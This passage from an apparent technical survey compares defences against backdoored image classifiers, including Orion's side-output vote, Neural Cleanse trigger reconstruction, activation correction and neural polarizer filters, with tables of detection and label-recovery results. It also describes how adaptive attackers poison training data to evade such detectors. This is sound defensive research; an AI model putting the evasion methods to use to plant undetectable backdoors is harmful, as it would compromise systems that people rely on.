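| 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.66 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.76 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.66 | 0.246 |
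| 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.76 | 0.598 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| Final | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | | |

The distances add up to 7.56 and the cosine terms to 1.058. Outputs 1 to 4 disagree with the final label, with confidences of 0.55, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.80, so determinacy is 2.50. The outlier score is 7.56 + 2 × 1.058 + 6 × 2.50, or about 24.7.

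Suppose the same truck appears without the trigger. The first four outputs are the same as before, the fifth and sixth give "truck" 0.90 and 0.95, and the final layer gives it 0.98. Consistency falls to 3.16 and stability to 0.44. Only output 3 still disagrees, so determinacy is 0.45 and the outlier score is about 6.7.

In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, each measure separated clean from triggered images reasonably well by itself. Consistency was the best of the three, and the combined score did better still. In *Evolution Is Also You Need*, seminar slides from the Beijing Institute of Technology, 李 (2024) objects that a defender has to choose too much by hand: the number of internal classifiers, their positions and the three weights. The objection has some force for the weights, because Huang and colleagues based them partly on how well each measure separated clean from triggered images, which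 a defender without triggered images can't check. But they report that similar weights suited the various datasets and attacks, so a defender could perhaps copy theirs.

### The threshold

Orion flags an image as triggered if its outlier score is higher than those of 95% of the clean reference images, so the defender can set the threshold without any triggered images.

Orion may flag more than the expected 5% of new clean images, because the reference images that set the threshold also trained the internal classifiers. A classifier is usually more accurate on its training images, so its predictions will agree with the final output more often on those images than on new ones. The threshold may then be too low for new clean images, and this problem is likely to be worse with fewer reference images.

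### The vote

For a flagged image, each side output that disagrees with the final label casts one vote for its own prediction. The class with the most votes becomes the new label:

R(x) = argmax_j Σ_{i=1}^{n−1} 1[P_i(x) = j and P_n(x) ≠ j]

If several classes tie, the one with the highest confidence wins.

In the example above, the side outputs predict truck, truck, car, truck, dog and dog, and the final label is "dog". The two votes for "dog" don't count because they match the final label. That leaves three votes for "truck" and one for "car", so Orion returns "truck". The defender only has to assume that the final label of a flagged image is wrong, and doesn't need to know that "dog" is the target class.

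The same assumption makes false alarms harmful, because the rule can never return the final label. If the network classified a clean image correctly and Orion wrongly flags it, the vote replaces the right label with a wrong one. This happens even if five of six side outputs agree with the final layer, because the single dissenting output then decides the label. The vote can correct a clean image's label only if the network had misclassified the image.

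The votes are also unweighted. A low-confidence prediction from the first classifier counts as much as a high-confidence one from the fourth, although accuracy on clean images rises with depth. Equal weighting is a reasonable compromise for triggered inputs, since the deeper classifiers are better at recognising objects but more likely to have switched to the target class. The vote should work best when the trigger takes effect late and the early classifiers are already fairly accurate. It should work poorly on difficult tasks, where several early classifiers may make the same mistake.

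### Detection across six attacks

Huang and colleagues tested detection on 500 clean and 500 triggered images at a time and averaged three runs. They report precision (the share of flagged images that carry the trigger), recall (the share of triggered images that get flagged) and the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, precision was 99.5% and recall 97.8%, so F1 was 98.6%.

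They compared Orion with Spectre, SCAn and Beatrix, three detectors that look for unusual statistics in the activations of a late layer. The table gives the F1 score of Orion in percent, followed by the best of the other three in brackets:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.6 (94.1) | 94.3 (93.0) | 94.4 (93.2) |
| Blended | 98.2 (94.9) | 90.8 (87.6) | 83.4 (82.9) |
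| WaNet | 98.7 (92.2) | 97.6 (92.4) | 81.4 (78.7) |
| Input-dependent (IAD) | 98.9 (92.5) | 93.4 (91.7) | not tested |
| Source-specific (TaCT) | 98.4 (93.4) | 89.4 (84.8) | not tested |
| Feature-hidden | 96.1 (10.2) | 90.3 (38.2) | not tested |

They left out the last three attacks on Tiny ImageNet because those attacks hardly succeeded there.

Orion has the highest score in every case, but its lead is modest except against the feature-hidden attack. That attack makes triggered images resemble clean ones in the activations that the other detectors examine. When it was used on CIFAR-10, Spectre found on average fewer than one of the 500 triggered images, while Orion found 493. The attack apparently does not hide triggered images in the earlier layers, where the side outputs still differ from the final one.

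Detection was weakest on Tiny ImageNet, where Orion missed 23% of the images with a blended trigger and 25% of those with a WaNet warp. The underlying network classified only about 45% to 47% of clean images correctly, and each internal classifier had just five reference images per class to learn from, so disagreement between an internal classifier and the final layer was a much noisier signal there.

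The reported precision and recall also allow an estimate of how many clean images Orion flagged. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, Orion flagged 489 triggered images with 99.5% precision, which implies two or three false alarms among the 500 clean images, or about 0.5%. The rate was near 7% for the feature-hidden attack on CIFAR-10 and near 10% for WaNet on Tiny ImageNet. Rates as low as 0.5% are surprising because the threshold is designed to flag 5% of the reference images, and the paper does not explain them. The precision figures apply only when half of all images carry a trigger. In normal use, triggered inputs would be rare, and most flagged images would be clean.

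### How much clean data the detector needs

Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with reference sets from 0.1% to 10% of the training data. For BadNets on CIFAR-10 they found a steep drop at the small end:

| Reference set | Images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 85.6% | 33.4% | 48.1% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 95.3% | 93.4% | 94.3% |
| 1% | 500 | 99.5% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 98.6% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
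| 10% | 5,000 | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

Using more than 500 images brings almost no improvement here. The collapse at 50 images seems atypical, since F1 stayed between 93.8% and 96.8% for the other five attacks on CIFAR-10 with the same 50 images. It would be odd if the plainest trigger were the hardest to detect, so the collapse is more likely due to bad luck with a tiny sample or with the training of one set of classifiers.

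The results on GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet are more consistent. A 0.1% sample of GTSRB is about 39 images, fewer than the number of classes, so some traffic signs have no example. For Tiny ImageNet, it is 100 images for 200 classes. With these sets, Orion still found 82% to 99% of the triggered images, but precision fell to 63% to 75%. By the same calculation as before, it flagged about a third of the clean traffic signs and 42% to 50% of the clean Tiny ImageNet photographs. The side outputs disagree with the final layer on nearly every image, including the triggered ones. A user who only wanted to reject triggered inputs would lose up to half of all clean images. A user who relied on the vote would do no better, because it would give a wrong label to every flagged clean image that the final layer had classified correctly.

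The related detector TED has a similar weakness. *TED++* reports that TED's AUROC falls below 0.7 with fewer than 100 clean CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random triggered image higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The improved version detects triggered inputs nearly perfectly with five images per class, but it does not restore their labels.

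### Which labels the vote restored

Huang and colleagues measured label recovery on CIFAR-10. The vote restored the original class in 80% of cases on average for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. It also succeeded for most images with input-dependent and feature-hidden triggers. It restored the original class in only about 20% of cases for TaCT, the source-specific attack.

The 80% is a good result for classifiers trained on 500 images. It is close to the 84% that Kaya and colleagues got from early exits, but the two numbers are not directly comparable, because the networks and triggers differed and Kaya and colleagues' test evidently included images of the target class. Huang and colleagues' backdoored networks classified about 91% of clean images correctly, about 11 points more than the vote achieved on triggered ones. Part of this gap probably comes from the vote's reliance on early layers,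 which are less accurate even on clean images. Huang and colleagues don't say whether the 80% covers all triggered inputs or only those that the detector flagged, but with recall near 98% for these attacks, the difference is at most about two points.

For BadNets, they also broke the result down by original class and found similar rates for every class, so the vote evidently doesn't depend on a few easy ones.

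The failure on TaCT is the most informative result. Huang and colleagues made the trigger work only on class 0, "airplane" in the usual numbering, and used "automobile" as the target class. The triggered training images that kept their correct labels showed dogs and horses. Huang and colleagues suggest that TaCT complicates the boundaries between classes, which makes the early predictions more varied even for clean images, so the vote often picks the wrong class.

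They offer this only as a possible reason and did not test it. In the BadNets network, airplanes were about as easy to restore as every other original class. The trigger was a 5 by 5 patch in both attacks, so its size can't explain the difference either. The way TaCT trains the network must matter, and it could have caused the varied early predictions. But the TaCT network classified 92.2% of clean images correctly, slightly more than the BadNets network, so any confusion between classes in the early layers must mostly have disappeared by the final layer.

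Detection worked on the same attack, with an F1 of 98.4%, because it only requires the early predictions to differ from the final one. Recovery also requires them to be right, and although the side outputs disagreed with "automobile", they rarely agreed on "airplane". Random guessing among the nine classes other than the final label would restore about 11% of the labels, so at 20% the vote extracted very little information about the original class. The activations may still have contained that information in a form that such simple classifiers, trained on 50 clean images per class, could not use.

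The recovery test covers only CIFAR-10. For GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, the paper gives detection results but no restored labels. The vote would probably do worst on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and five reference images for each.

### An attacker who knows about the side outputs

Orion depends on early predictions that differ from the final one, so an attacker who knows about it would try to make the two agree. Huang and colleagues simulated an attacker who controls the training, attaches their own side outputs, and trains the network to predict the target class for triggered inputs both at these side outputs and at the end. The resulting backdoor succeeded on 99.24% of triggered inputs. Clean accuracy was 88.22%, a few points below that of most of the ordinary backdoored CIFAR-10 networks.

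Orion's F1 score was 6.7% when it used the attacker's side outputs and 97.2% when the defender trained new ones on a separate set of clean images. The attacker had made the network agree with one set of side outputs, and this agreement did not carry over to another set. A defender should therefore not rely on side outputs that come with a downloaded network.

Huang and colleagues conclude that Orion can withstand informed attackers as long as the defender has a private clean reference set, but their single experiment with one attack strategy supports a somewhat narrower claim. Their attacker adjusted the predictions of known classifiers, but an attacker could instead try to change the hidden activations that any classifier must rely on. Dong and colleagues argue that their backdoor for networks with early exits does this. It brings the activations of triggered images closer to those of the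 target class, so internal classifiers should still assign the images to that class after the user retrains the classifiers. Nobody appears to have tried that attack on Orion, but it targets the step that protected Orion in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also describes how attackers can defeat TED's layer-by-layer comparison through the choice of training data alone, by making the path of triggered images through the layers look more like that of clean ones. Mo and colleagues, who had developed TED themselves, restored most of its accuracy by comparing each image with the typical path for its predicted class and giving more weight to the most informative layers. Orion measures a different quantity, so the attack may not transfer, but TED's strong results against standard attacks did not hold against poisoned data designed to evade it.

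The experiment also measured only detection. A defender who catches 97% of such inputs might still be unable to restore their labels, as the TaCT result shows. Huang and colleagues do not report how the vote performed against the informed attacker.

### Orion since 2023

The recovery figures for Orion come from the team that designed it, and no independent team seems to have published a test of the method. The review of defence papers by Abad and colleagues covers nine conferences, but not IJCAI, where Orion appeared. The slides by 李 only summarise the original results.

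In the more recent *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that defences based on a suspect network's own internals are fragile because the attacker may have shaped those internals. Their method, PRISM, also classifies every image with a trusted vision-language model, a general model trained on a huge collection of images and text. If this second model gives too little support to the suspect network's label, PRISM returns the second model's label instead. Xu and colleagues report attack success rates below 1% on CIFAR-10 and a slight gain in clean accuracy. They compared PRISM with eight other defences, but not with Orion.

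PRISM handles false alarms better than a vote that excludes the final label, because its trusted model can choose the same class as the suspect network. A clean image that PRISM wrongly flags can therefore keep its correct label. PRISM also works when the backdoored network retains no information about the original class. However, the user has to run a second and often much larger model on every image, and that model must be good at the task. General vision-language models are often weaker than a dedicated classifier on specialised images, so PRISM adapts its reference points for each class to the images it receives. A user whose trusted model performs well enough on the task may not need the suspect network at all. Orion is more useful when no such model exists and the defender has only a few hundred clean images.

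## Using a reconstructed trigger to infer or restore the original class

Orion works without knowing the trigger, so it can only look for disagreement between early and late predictions. A defender can often learn more by estimating the trigger from the backdoored network. The defender can then stamp this reconstructed trigger onto clean images, whose original classes are known, and observe how it changes their activations. The next step is to recognise those changes in a new image or undo them.

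### Searching for the smallest trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), introduced the usual way to reconstruct a trigger. The defender takes some clean images and, for each class t in turn, searches for a mask m and a pattern p that make the network assign the stamped images x' to t. The stamping works just as it does for the attacker. Gradient descent adjusts m and p to reduce

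CE(f(x'), t) + λ‖m‖₁

The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the network gives class t a high score. The second is the sum of the mask's entries, so it favours small, faint triggers. λ balances the two terms. The implementation in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) uses λ = 0.02, adds a slight penalty for ragged masks, and stops once the average score for t reaches 0.99.

Some change will lead to any class, if only because the search can paint a picture of that class over the image. For the target class of a patch backdoor, a few pixels are enough, because the poisoned data taught the network a shortcut. An unusually small mask therefore points to the target class. Neural Cleanse measures "unusually small" with an anomaly index:

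index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 12, 60, 64, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85 and 90. The median is 73.5 and the MAD is 8. The smallest mask is 61.5 below the median, so its index is 61.5 / (1.4826 × 8), or about 5.2. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), a network with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor.

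Wang, Yao and colleagues then repair the network by fine-tuning it on a tenth of the clean training set. They stamp the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of those images but keep the correct labels, which teaches the network to ignore the trigger. This repair is the baseline for the methods below.

The search can fail in several ways. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that an attacker can choose a trigger with a large mask, such as a natural-looking reflection, which passes the size test even if the defender reconstructs it correctly. The search can also get stuck and miss the simple patches it was designed to find. In one CIFAR-10 example, the reconstructed "trigger" for the class "airplane" resembled an airplane. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* notes that the usual methods assume a fixed pattern of pixels, so they fail on triggers such as a change of artistic style.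 *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a vision transformer backdoor that responds when several trigger parts appear together, and ranking the classes by mask size did not identify its target class.

These failures are common even with standard attacks. In *Neural Polarizer*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) ran Neural Cleanse against eight backdoors on CIFAR-10. Four, including the blended trigger and WaNet, still succeeded on at least 97% of triggered inputs afterwards. In three of those four, clean accuracy was unchanged to the second decimal, so the search had probably found no suspect class and the repair never began.

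### Comparing a suspect image with stamped ones

Xi Li, Zhen Xiang, David Miller and George Kesidis designed the method in *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* for a defender who has already found the target class and reconstructed the trigger. The reconstruction often looks quite different from the real trigger, so the defender can't reliably search for it in a new image's pixels or subtract it from them. But both triggers lead the network to the same wrong label, so the researchers expected them to activate much the same neurons in the deep layers.

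The method has four steps:

1. The defender stamps the reconstructed trigger on 100 clean images of each class other than the target class.
2. The network processes these images, along with 100 unstamped images of the target class. The defender records the activations of the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores.
3. For each class, the defender fits a Gaussian mixture to the activations. This is a probability distribution built by adding several bell-shaped ones, so it can describe a cloud of points with more than one centre.
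4. When the network assigns a new image to the target class, the defender computes how likely its activations a are under each mixture and picks the class argmax_c P(a | θ_c), where θ_c are the parameters of the mixture for class c.

If the likeliest class is the target class, the image keeps its label. Otherwise, the defender treats the image as triggered and takes the likeliest class as the original one. Suppose the target class is "truck", and the log-likelihoods of a suspect image are −410 for clean trucks, −290 for stamped deer and −265 for stamped frogs. The method returns "frog". Comparing the image with clean frogs would work less well, because the trigger has moved its activations away from those of clean frogs.

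The team tested the method on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with three triggers: a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, a single bright pixel, and a 3 by 3 white box. For each trigger they poisoned either 1,000 images of one class or 100 images of each of the nine non-target classes. The backdoored networks classified 93% to 94% of clean images correctly. The last column of the table gives the recovered accuracy of Neural Cleanse fine-tuning at its best learning rate, which is the size of the steps by which training changes the weights:

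| Trigger | Classes poisoned | Triggered inputs detected | Recovered accuracy | Neural Cleanse, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | one | 99.2% | 83.9% | 94.4% |
| Chessboard | nine | 99.97% | 69.5% | 87.7% |
| Single pixel | one | 98.1% | 77.3% | 88.3% |
| Single pixel | nine | 94.5% | 63.2% | 89.6% |
| White box | one | 98.5% | 86.1% | 86.7% |
| White box | nine | 99.9% | 89.5% | 80.9% |

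Detection was nearly perfect, and the method flagged none of the clean target-class images. As with Orion, inferring the original class was harder, and recovered accuracy ranged from 63% to 89%.

Fine-tuning recovered more labels than fitting the mixtures in five of the six cases, but only at the best of several learning rates. For the white box with nine poisoned classes, it recovered an accuracy of 80.9% at a learning rate of 0.01, 60.3% at 0.1 and 42.9% at 1. Rates below 0.01 also did worse, with 63.5% at 0.0001. A defender has no real triggered inputs for choosing the rate, although held-out clean images stamped with the reconstructed trigger might work instead. Fitting the mixtures requires no learning rate and leaves the network unchanged.

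The team also tried the method at earlier layers, where it detected triggered inputs almost as well but inferred their classes less accurately. For the chessboard with one poisoned class, recovered accuracy fell from 83.9% at the penultimate layer to 79.0%, 70.4%, 61.2% and 53.5% at the four convolutional layers before it. Kaya and colleagues saw the opposite trend with their internal classifiers.

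On other datasets, recovered accuracy was 94% to 98% for handwritten digits and 69% to 80% for small pictures of clothing. On photographs of 20 public figures, it was 72% for a square trigger and 55% for a watermark, and the method also flagged 14% of the clean target-class photographs. There were only five reference images per person, which is very few for estimating a probability distribution over a whole layer.

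All of these results assume that the defender identified the right target class, and the team excluded other cases from the outset. The reconstructed triggers were also effective. Stamped on clean test images, they made the network predict the target class 93.5% to 100% of the time. If the defender suspects the wrong class, the method never examines the triggered inputs, because it checks only images that the network assigns to the suspected class. If the class is right but the reconstructed trigger activates different neurons from the real one, the mixtures describe the wrong regions. A triggered input might still look unlike a clean truck, so the method could still detect it, but the most likely of the remaining classes could easily be wrong.

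### Moving the activations back

The same four researchers later tried to undo the trigger's effect in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2023). They start from the observation that a trigger shifts the activations of different images in a similar way. If the defender can reverse this shift at every neuron, the remaining layers receive roughly the same input as they would without the trigger and should return the original class.

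Their correction replaces each activation z with

h(z) = max{min{(z − μ)/σ, ω}, v}

Each neuron has its own four parameters. μ shifts the distribution of activations, σ stretches or shrinks it, and ω and v cap extreme values at the top and bottom. Suppose a neuron's activations average 0.4 on clean images, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 1.6 on stamped images, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Setting μ = 0.8 and σ = 2 gives the stamped activations the same mean and standard deviation as the clean ones. An activation of 2.0 on a stamped image then becomes (2.0 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.6.

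Real activations rarely follow a bell curve, so matching the mean and spread isn't enough. Li and colleagues instead compare histograms. For neuron j in layer l, let p_{j,l} be the histogram of its activations on clean images and q_{j,l} the histogram of its corrected activations on stamped ones. They choose all the parameters together to minimize

Σ_{j,l} D(p_{j,l} ‖ q_{j,l})

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. In their main experiments it is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the bars of the two histograms. Gradient descent needs a smooth function, so they replace the sharp edges of the bars with steep sigmoid curves.

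Most modern networks already have batch normalization layers, which subtract a stored mean from each activation and divide by a stored standard deviation. Where such a layer exists, Li and colleagues adjust these stored numbers and leave the trained weights unchanged. A ResNet-18 has fewer than 10,000 of these numbers, compared with about 11 million trained weights.

A theorem supports the idea in a simplified setting with two classes, normally distributed inputs and one hidden layer. Under mild conditions, recovered accuracy rises steadily as the correction brings the triggered distribution closer to the clean one, and with a full correction it equals the network's accuracy on clean images of the original class. With two classes, any answer other than the target class is correct, so the theorem does not address the difficulty of choosing among nine other classes.

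At test time, the defender keeps the original network f and the corrected version g. If f returns a label other than the suspected target class, the defender accepts it. Otherwise, the defender also runs the image through g and uses g's label. Most clean images therefore need only one pass and can't lose a correct label. An image sent to g can keep its label if g agrees with f, whereas Orion's vote must change the label of every flagged image.

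Li and colleagues gave the defender 100 clean images per class and tested nine kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, each with a single target class:

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch | 91.2% → 90.3% | 95.7% → 1.4% | 88.4% |
| Chessboard | 91.4% → 90.7% | 96.9% → 1.3% | 87.9% |
| Single pixel | 91.4% → 90.6% | 89.1% → 1.0% | 88.6% |
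| Optimized, few pixels | 91.4% → 90.7% | 99.9% → 0.3% | 89.2% |
| Optimized, faint | 91.3% → 90.1% | 98.9% → 0.4% | 83.8% |
| WaNet | 90.3% → 89.5% | 91.5% → 0.4% | 85.3% |
| Label-consistent | 90.6% → 89.7% | 93.0% → 5.9% | 80.6% |
| Blended cartoon figure | 92.6% → 89.4% | 97.3% → 12.8% | 62.5% |
| Sine wave | 92.7% → 87.2% | 99.9% → 1.6% | 33.6% |

For the first six triggers, recovered accuracy was within about two to seven points of clean accuracy. The improvement over the Gaussian mixtures was large where the mixtures had done badly. With the chessboard trigger and nine poisoned classes, the team recovered 69.5% of the labels in 2021 and 87.9% with the newer method, using the same architecture and number of clean images. A likely reason is that the network's last layer, trained on 50,000 images, distinguishes classes better than a mixture fitted to 100 images per class.

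The correction fails most clearly on the sine-wave trigger, a pattern of stripes across the whole image. It stopped the attack almost completely but restored only a third of the original labels, so about 65% of triggered inputs received a label that was neither the target class nor the original one. None of the five competing methods recovered more than 33%. The reconstructed trigger may have been a poor substitute for the stripes, or the stripes may hide too much of the picture. Repeating the correction with the real trigger would help distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues do not report such a test.

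The histograms could also be a weak point because they describe one neuron at a time. Every image gets the same correction at a given neuron, much as in the later method by Ahlers and colleagues, which subtracts an average trigger direction. Each neuron's histogram can match even when the combination of activations for an individual image is still wrong.

Close agreement between the distributions isn't sufficient either. Fine-tuning with Neural Cleanse brought clean and triggered activations closer together than the correction did for most of the triggers, but it recovered fewer labels (85.3% for the patch). Changing millions of weights with only 1,000 images had lowered clean accuracy from 91.2% to 88.0%, which left less accuracy to restore. The difference grew when the defender had only ten images per class, with the correction still recovering 88.1% of the labels for the patch and fine-tuning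 recovering 68.4%.

The main harm is to clean images of the target class. g gave between 11% and 20% of them a different label, so they counted as triggered, compared with none in the 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10. For the patch, the rate was 13.9%. Since the target class makes up a tenth of the test images, that alone would lower overall clean accuracy by up to 1.4 points. The measured loss was 0.9 points, possibly because g also corrected some images that f had wrongly assigned to the target class.

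On other datasets, recovered accuracy mostly stayed close to clean accuracy:

| Dataset | Triggers tested | Clean accuracy after correction | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 5 | 94.0% to 95.5% | 89.5% to 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 67.7% to 68.6% | 52.2% to 65.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1 | 51.8% | 49.7% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 1 | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| VGGFace2 (18 faces) | 1 | 89.2% | 88.9% |

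The clean accuracy before the correction matters too. On ImageNette, it was 86.3%, seven points higher than after the correction. The equal figures in the table don't show this loss.

Li and colleagues also tested the method against an attack that trains the network to keep triggered activations close to clean ones. This should leave a smaller shift to correct, but the method still recovered 85.0% of the labels and reduced the attack success rate from 99.8% to 0.7%.

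The correction depends on the reconstruction at two points, the first of which is detection. If the search finds no suspect class, the defender does nothing, and if it finds the wrong one, labels for the real target class go unchecked. Li and colleagues detected all their attacks, but they used one search method for patches and another for faint patterns. A defender doesn't know which kind to expect and would have to run both. Their anomaly threshold of 7 worked for most triggers, but they lowered it to 3 for WaNet because the reconstructed triggers for harmless classes were small as well. In one attack with several target classes, the search also flagged a harmless pair of classes, which they ruled out by comparing trigger sizes.

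The correction also depends on the reconstructed trigger, because the parameters of h are fitted to the shift it causes. If the real trigger shifts other neurons, g leaves part of that trigger's effect in place and adds a distortion of its own. The prediction could then still be the target class or, as with most of the sine-wave images, a third class.

### A filter trained on many possible triggers

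A defender can avoid relying on a single reconstructed trigger by preparing the network for many possible triggers. Zhu, Wei and colleagues do this with one extra layer, which they call a neural polarizer after the optical filter that lets through only light waves of a certain orientation. The idea is that a triggered input's activations contain evidence of both the original class and the trigger, and the layer should pass on only the evidence of the original class.

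The layer is a 1 × 1 convolution followed by batch normalization. At each position in the image, it replaces the outputs of the preceding layer's filters with weighted sums of them. With 512 filters, this takes 512 × 512, or about 262,000, weights. The layer initially passes its input through unchanged, and training adjusts only this layer.

Training alternates between two steps. For each clean image x with label y, the defender first finds the highest-scoring wrong class, y', and computes a small change δ to the pixels that pushes the image towards y' as strongly as possible. The changed image x + δ stands in for a triggered input. The defender then adjusts the layer to reduce

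λ₁L_clean + λ₂L_attack + λ₃L_restore

The three losses, with s_k(x) for the score of class k on image x, are:

- L_clean = −log s_y(x), which keeps clean images correct.
- L_attack = −log(1 − s_{y'}(x + δ)), which penalizes a high score for the suspected target class.
- L_restore = −log s_y(x + δ) − log(1 − max_{k≠y} s_k(x + δ)), which rewards the original class and penalizes its strongest rival.

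The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are 1, 0.4 and 0.4. Suppose y is "truck", y' is "dog", and the changed image scores 0.2 for "truck" and 0.7 for "dog". L_attack is then 1.20 and L_restore is 2.81. If training the layer raises "truck" to 0.90 and lowers "dog" to 0.05, the two losses fall to 0.05 and 0.16, respectively.

L_restore makes recovery an explicit training goal, and its first term had a large effect against the blended trigger on CIFAR-10. Adding only L_attack to L_clean left an attack success rate of 98.3%. Adding only the first term of L_restore reduced it to 2.0%, and using all the terms reduced it to 0.4%.

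Zhu and colleagues gave the defender 5% of the training images. Across their eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the filter lowered the average attack success rate from 94.9% to 1.6% and average clean accuracy from 92.9% to 90.7%. Clean accuracy fell further on Tiny ImageNet, from 56.1% to 49.8% for the patch trigger. With only 50 clean CIFAR-10 images, the filter still held the three attacks they tested to success rates of 0.2% to 10.8%, with clean accuracy of 87% to 89%. The filter worked best in the deeper layers. In shallow layers it lowered accuracy, since a slight change there can grow large by the end of the network.

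The weak point is guessing the target class. For a clean picture of a truck, the highest-scoring wrong class may be "automobile" because the two look alike, even though the attacker's target is "dog". When Zhu and colleagues told the defender the true target class, average clean accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.1%, and the attack success rate fell slightly, to 1.2%.

### Letting the attack reveal its target

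Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer*, examined this weakness by training the filter against one attack on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of changed images. Aiming the changes at the attacker's real target class removed the backdoor steadily with little loss of accuracy, while aiming them at a wrong class left it in place. With random targets or no target, the attack success rate fluctuated during training.

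In their solution, the defender trains a filter for each class, then runs each test image through the network twice. The first pass uses no filter and gives a label. The second pass uses the filter trained for that label. If the attack succeeded, the first label is the target class, so the second pass uses the right filter without the defender having to estimate the target.

The method has three versions. The simplest trains a separate layer for each class, which took more than eight hours on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The other two share one layer across classes and give it the label as additional input, either as an extra channel or through a mechanism that changes how strongly the layer weights its inputs. Both took less than nine minutes.

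The last version, which they call attention-based, did best overall. The averages below cover seven attacks on CIFAR-10, each with a single target class:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| 2023 filter | 90.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 filter, attention-based | 91.8% | 0.5% |

Across ten attacks on GTSRB, the average attack success rate was 0.2% with the attention-based filter and 3.9% with the 2023 version. The attention-based filter did not reduce clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also used the two passes to detect triggered images, treating an image as triggered if its label changed between passes. This caught 99.7% of triggered inputs on average and flagged 5.5% of clean images.

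How many original labels the filters restore is less clear. In both papers, the main results give clean accuracy, attack success rate and a combination of the two, the defence effectiveness rating:

DER = [max(0, drop in attack success rate) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

The DER formula does not include recovered accuracy. Li and colleagues' correction for the sine wave would have a DER of 96%, although it restored only 34% of the labels. The filters probably restore a much larger share, since L_restore trains them to return the original class.

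The 2025 version removes the risk of a wrong target class, but the training changes must still resemble the real trigger's effect. Zhu and colleagues prove that their training objective is an upper bound on the attack success rate if the attack always succeeds without the defence and the trigger changes the image by no more than the limit used in training. For CIFAR-10, that limit is 3, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. A white square of 5 by 5 pixels affects 75 colour values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the square changes each by 0.5, the total change is about 4.3, which is outside the guarantee. The filter may well still work in such a case, as the patch results suggest, but the evidence for that is experimental. The proof also covers only how often the attacker's label appears, so a filter could meet the bound and still return another wrong class.

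## Training a network with a separate output for the backdoor

The defences described so far start from a finished network. A company that trains its own classifier on images from the web can't trust the data, but it controls the training and can observe how the network learns each image. In the review by Abad and colleagues, 33% of the defences act during training.

Some of these defences give the network a second output and steer the backdoor into it. A recent example is *EarlyExodus* (Douch, Abid and colleagues, 2025), which trains an early exit to give the attacker's label on triggered inputs so that the final exit can keep giving the original class. This reverses the roles used by Kaya and colleagues, who added early exits to a finished network and relied on the shallow predictions because the trigger had not yet taken effect there.

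### EarlyExodus

Douch and colleagues add early-exit branches to the network and train them with a divergence objective, a loss that falls when the exits disagree on poisoned images. At test time, the final exit supplies the label and the early exit helps detect the attack. If the early exit predicts "automobile" and the final exit predicts "frog", the image probably carries a trigger and "automobile" is probably the target class. The method is meant for small devices, where early exits normally save computation. That saving is lost here because a device that stopped at the early exit would return the attacker's label for a poisoned image.

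The experiments covered three networks (ResNet-32, the lightweight GhostNet, and LeNet-5, a small classic design for handwritten digits) and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB). Across seven attacks, the average attack success rate fell to about 3%, and clean accuracy dropped by less than 2%. According to the paper's abstract, the final exit classifies poisoned inputs correctly, but the abstract doesn't give the share classified correctly, which could be anything up to about 97%.

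The final exit is the hard part of such an objective. Suppose the training set contains an image of a frog with a white square, labelled "automobile". The early exit can learn this label in the usual way. The final exit should output "frog", but nothing in the dataset identifies the image as a frog. The defender therefore has to keep the final exit from learning "automobile" and find the correct label another way. The abstract doesn't specify the terms of the loss or how the method recognises poisoned images, but three related defences show the options.

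### Confining the backdoor to the last layers

The oldest of the three gets the right labels from a clean reference set. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, divide the network into a stem, which contains most of the layers, and a small classification head. They attach a second head that tries to redraw the input image from the stem's output, then train everything on the poisoned data to reduce

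L_class + λ₁(‖x̂ − x‖₂ + λ₂TV(x̂))

L_class is the usual classification loss, x is the input image, and x̂ is the redrawn image. TV, the total variation, penalizes large differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms.

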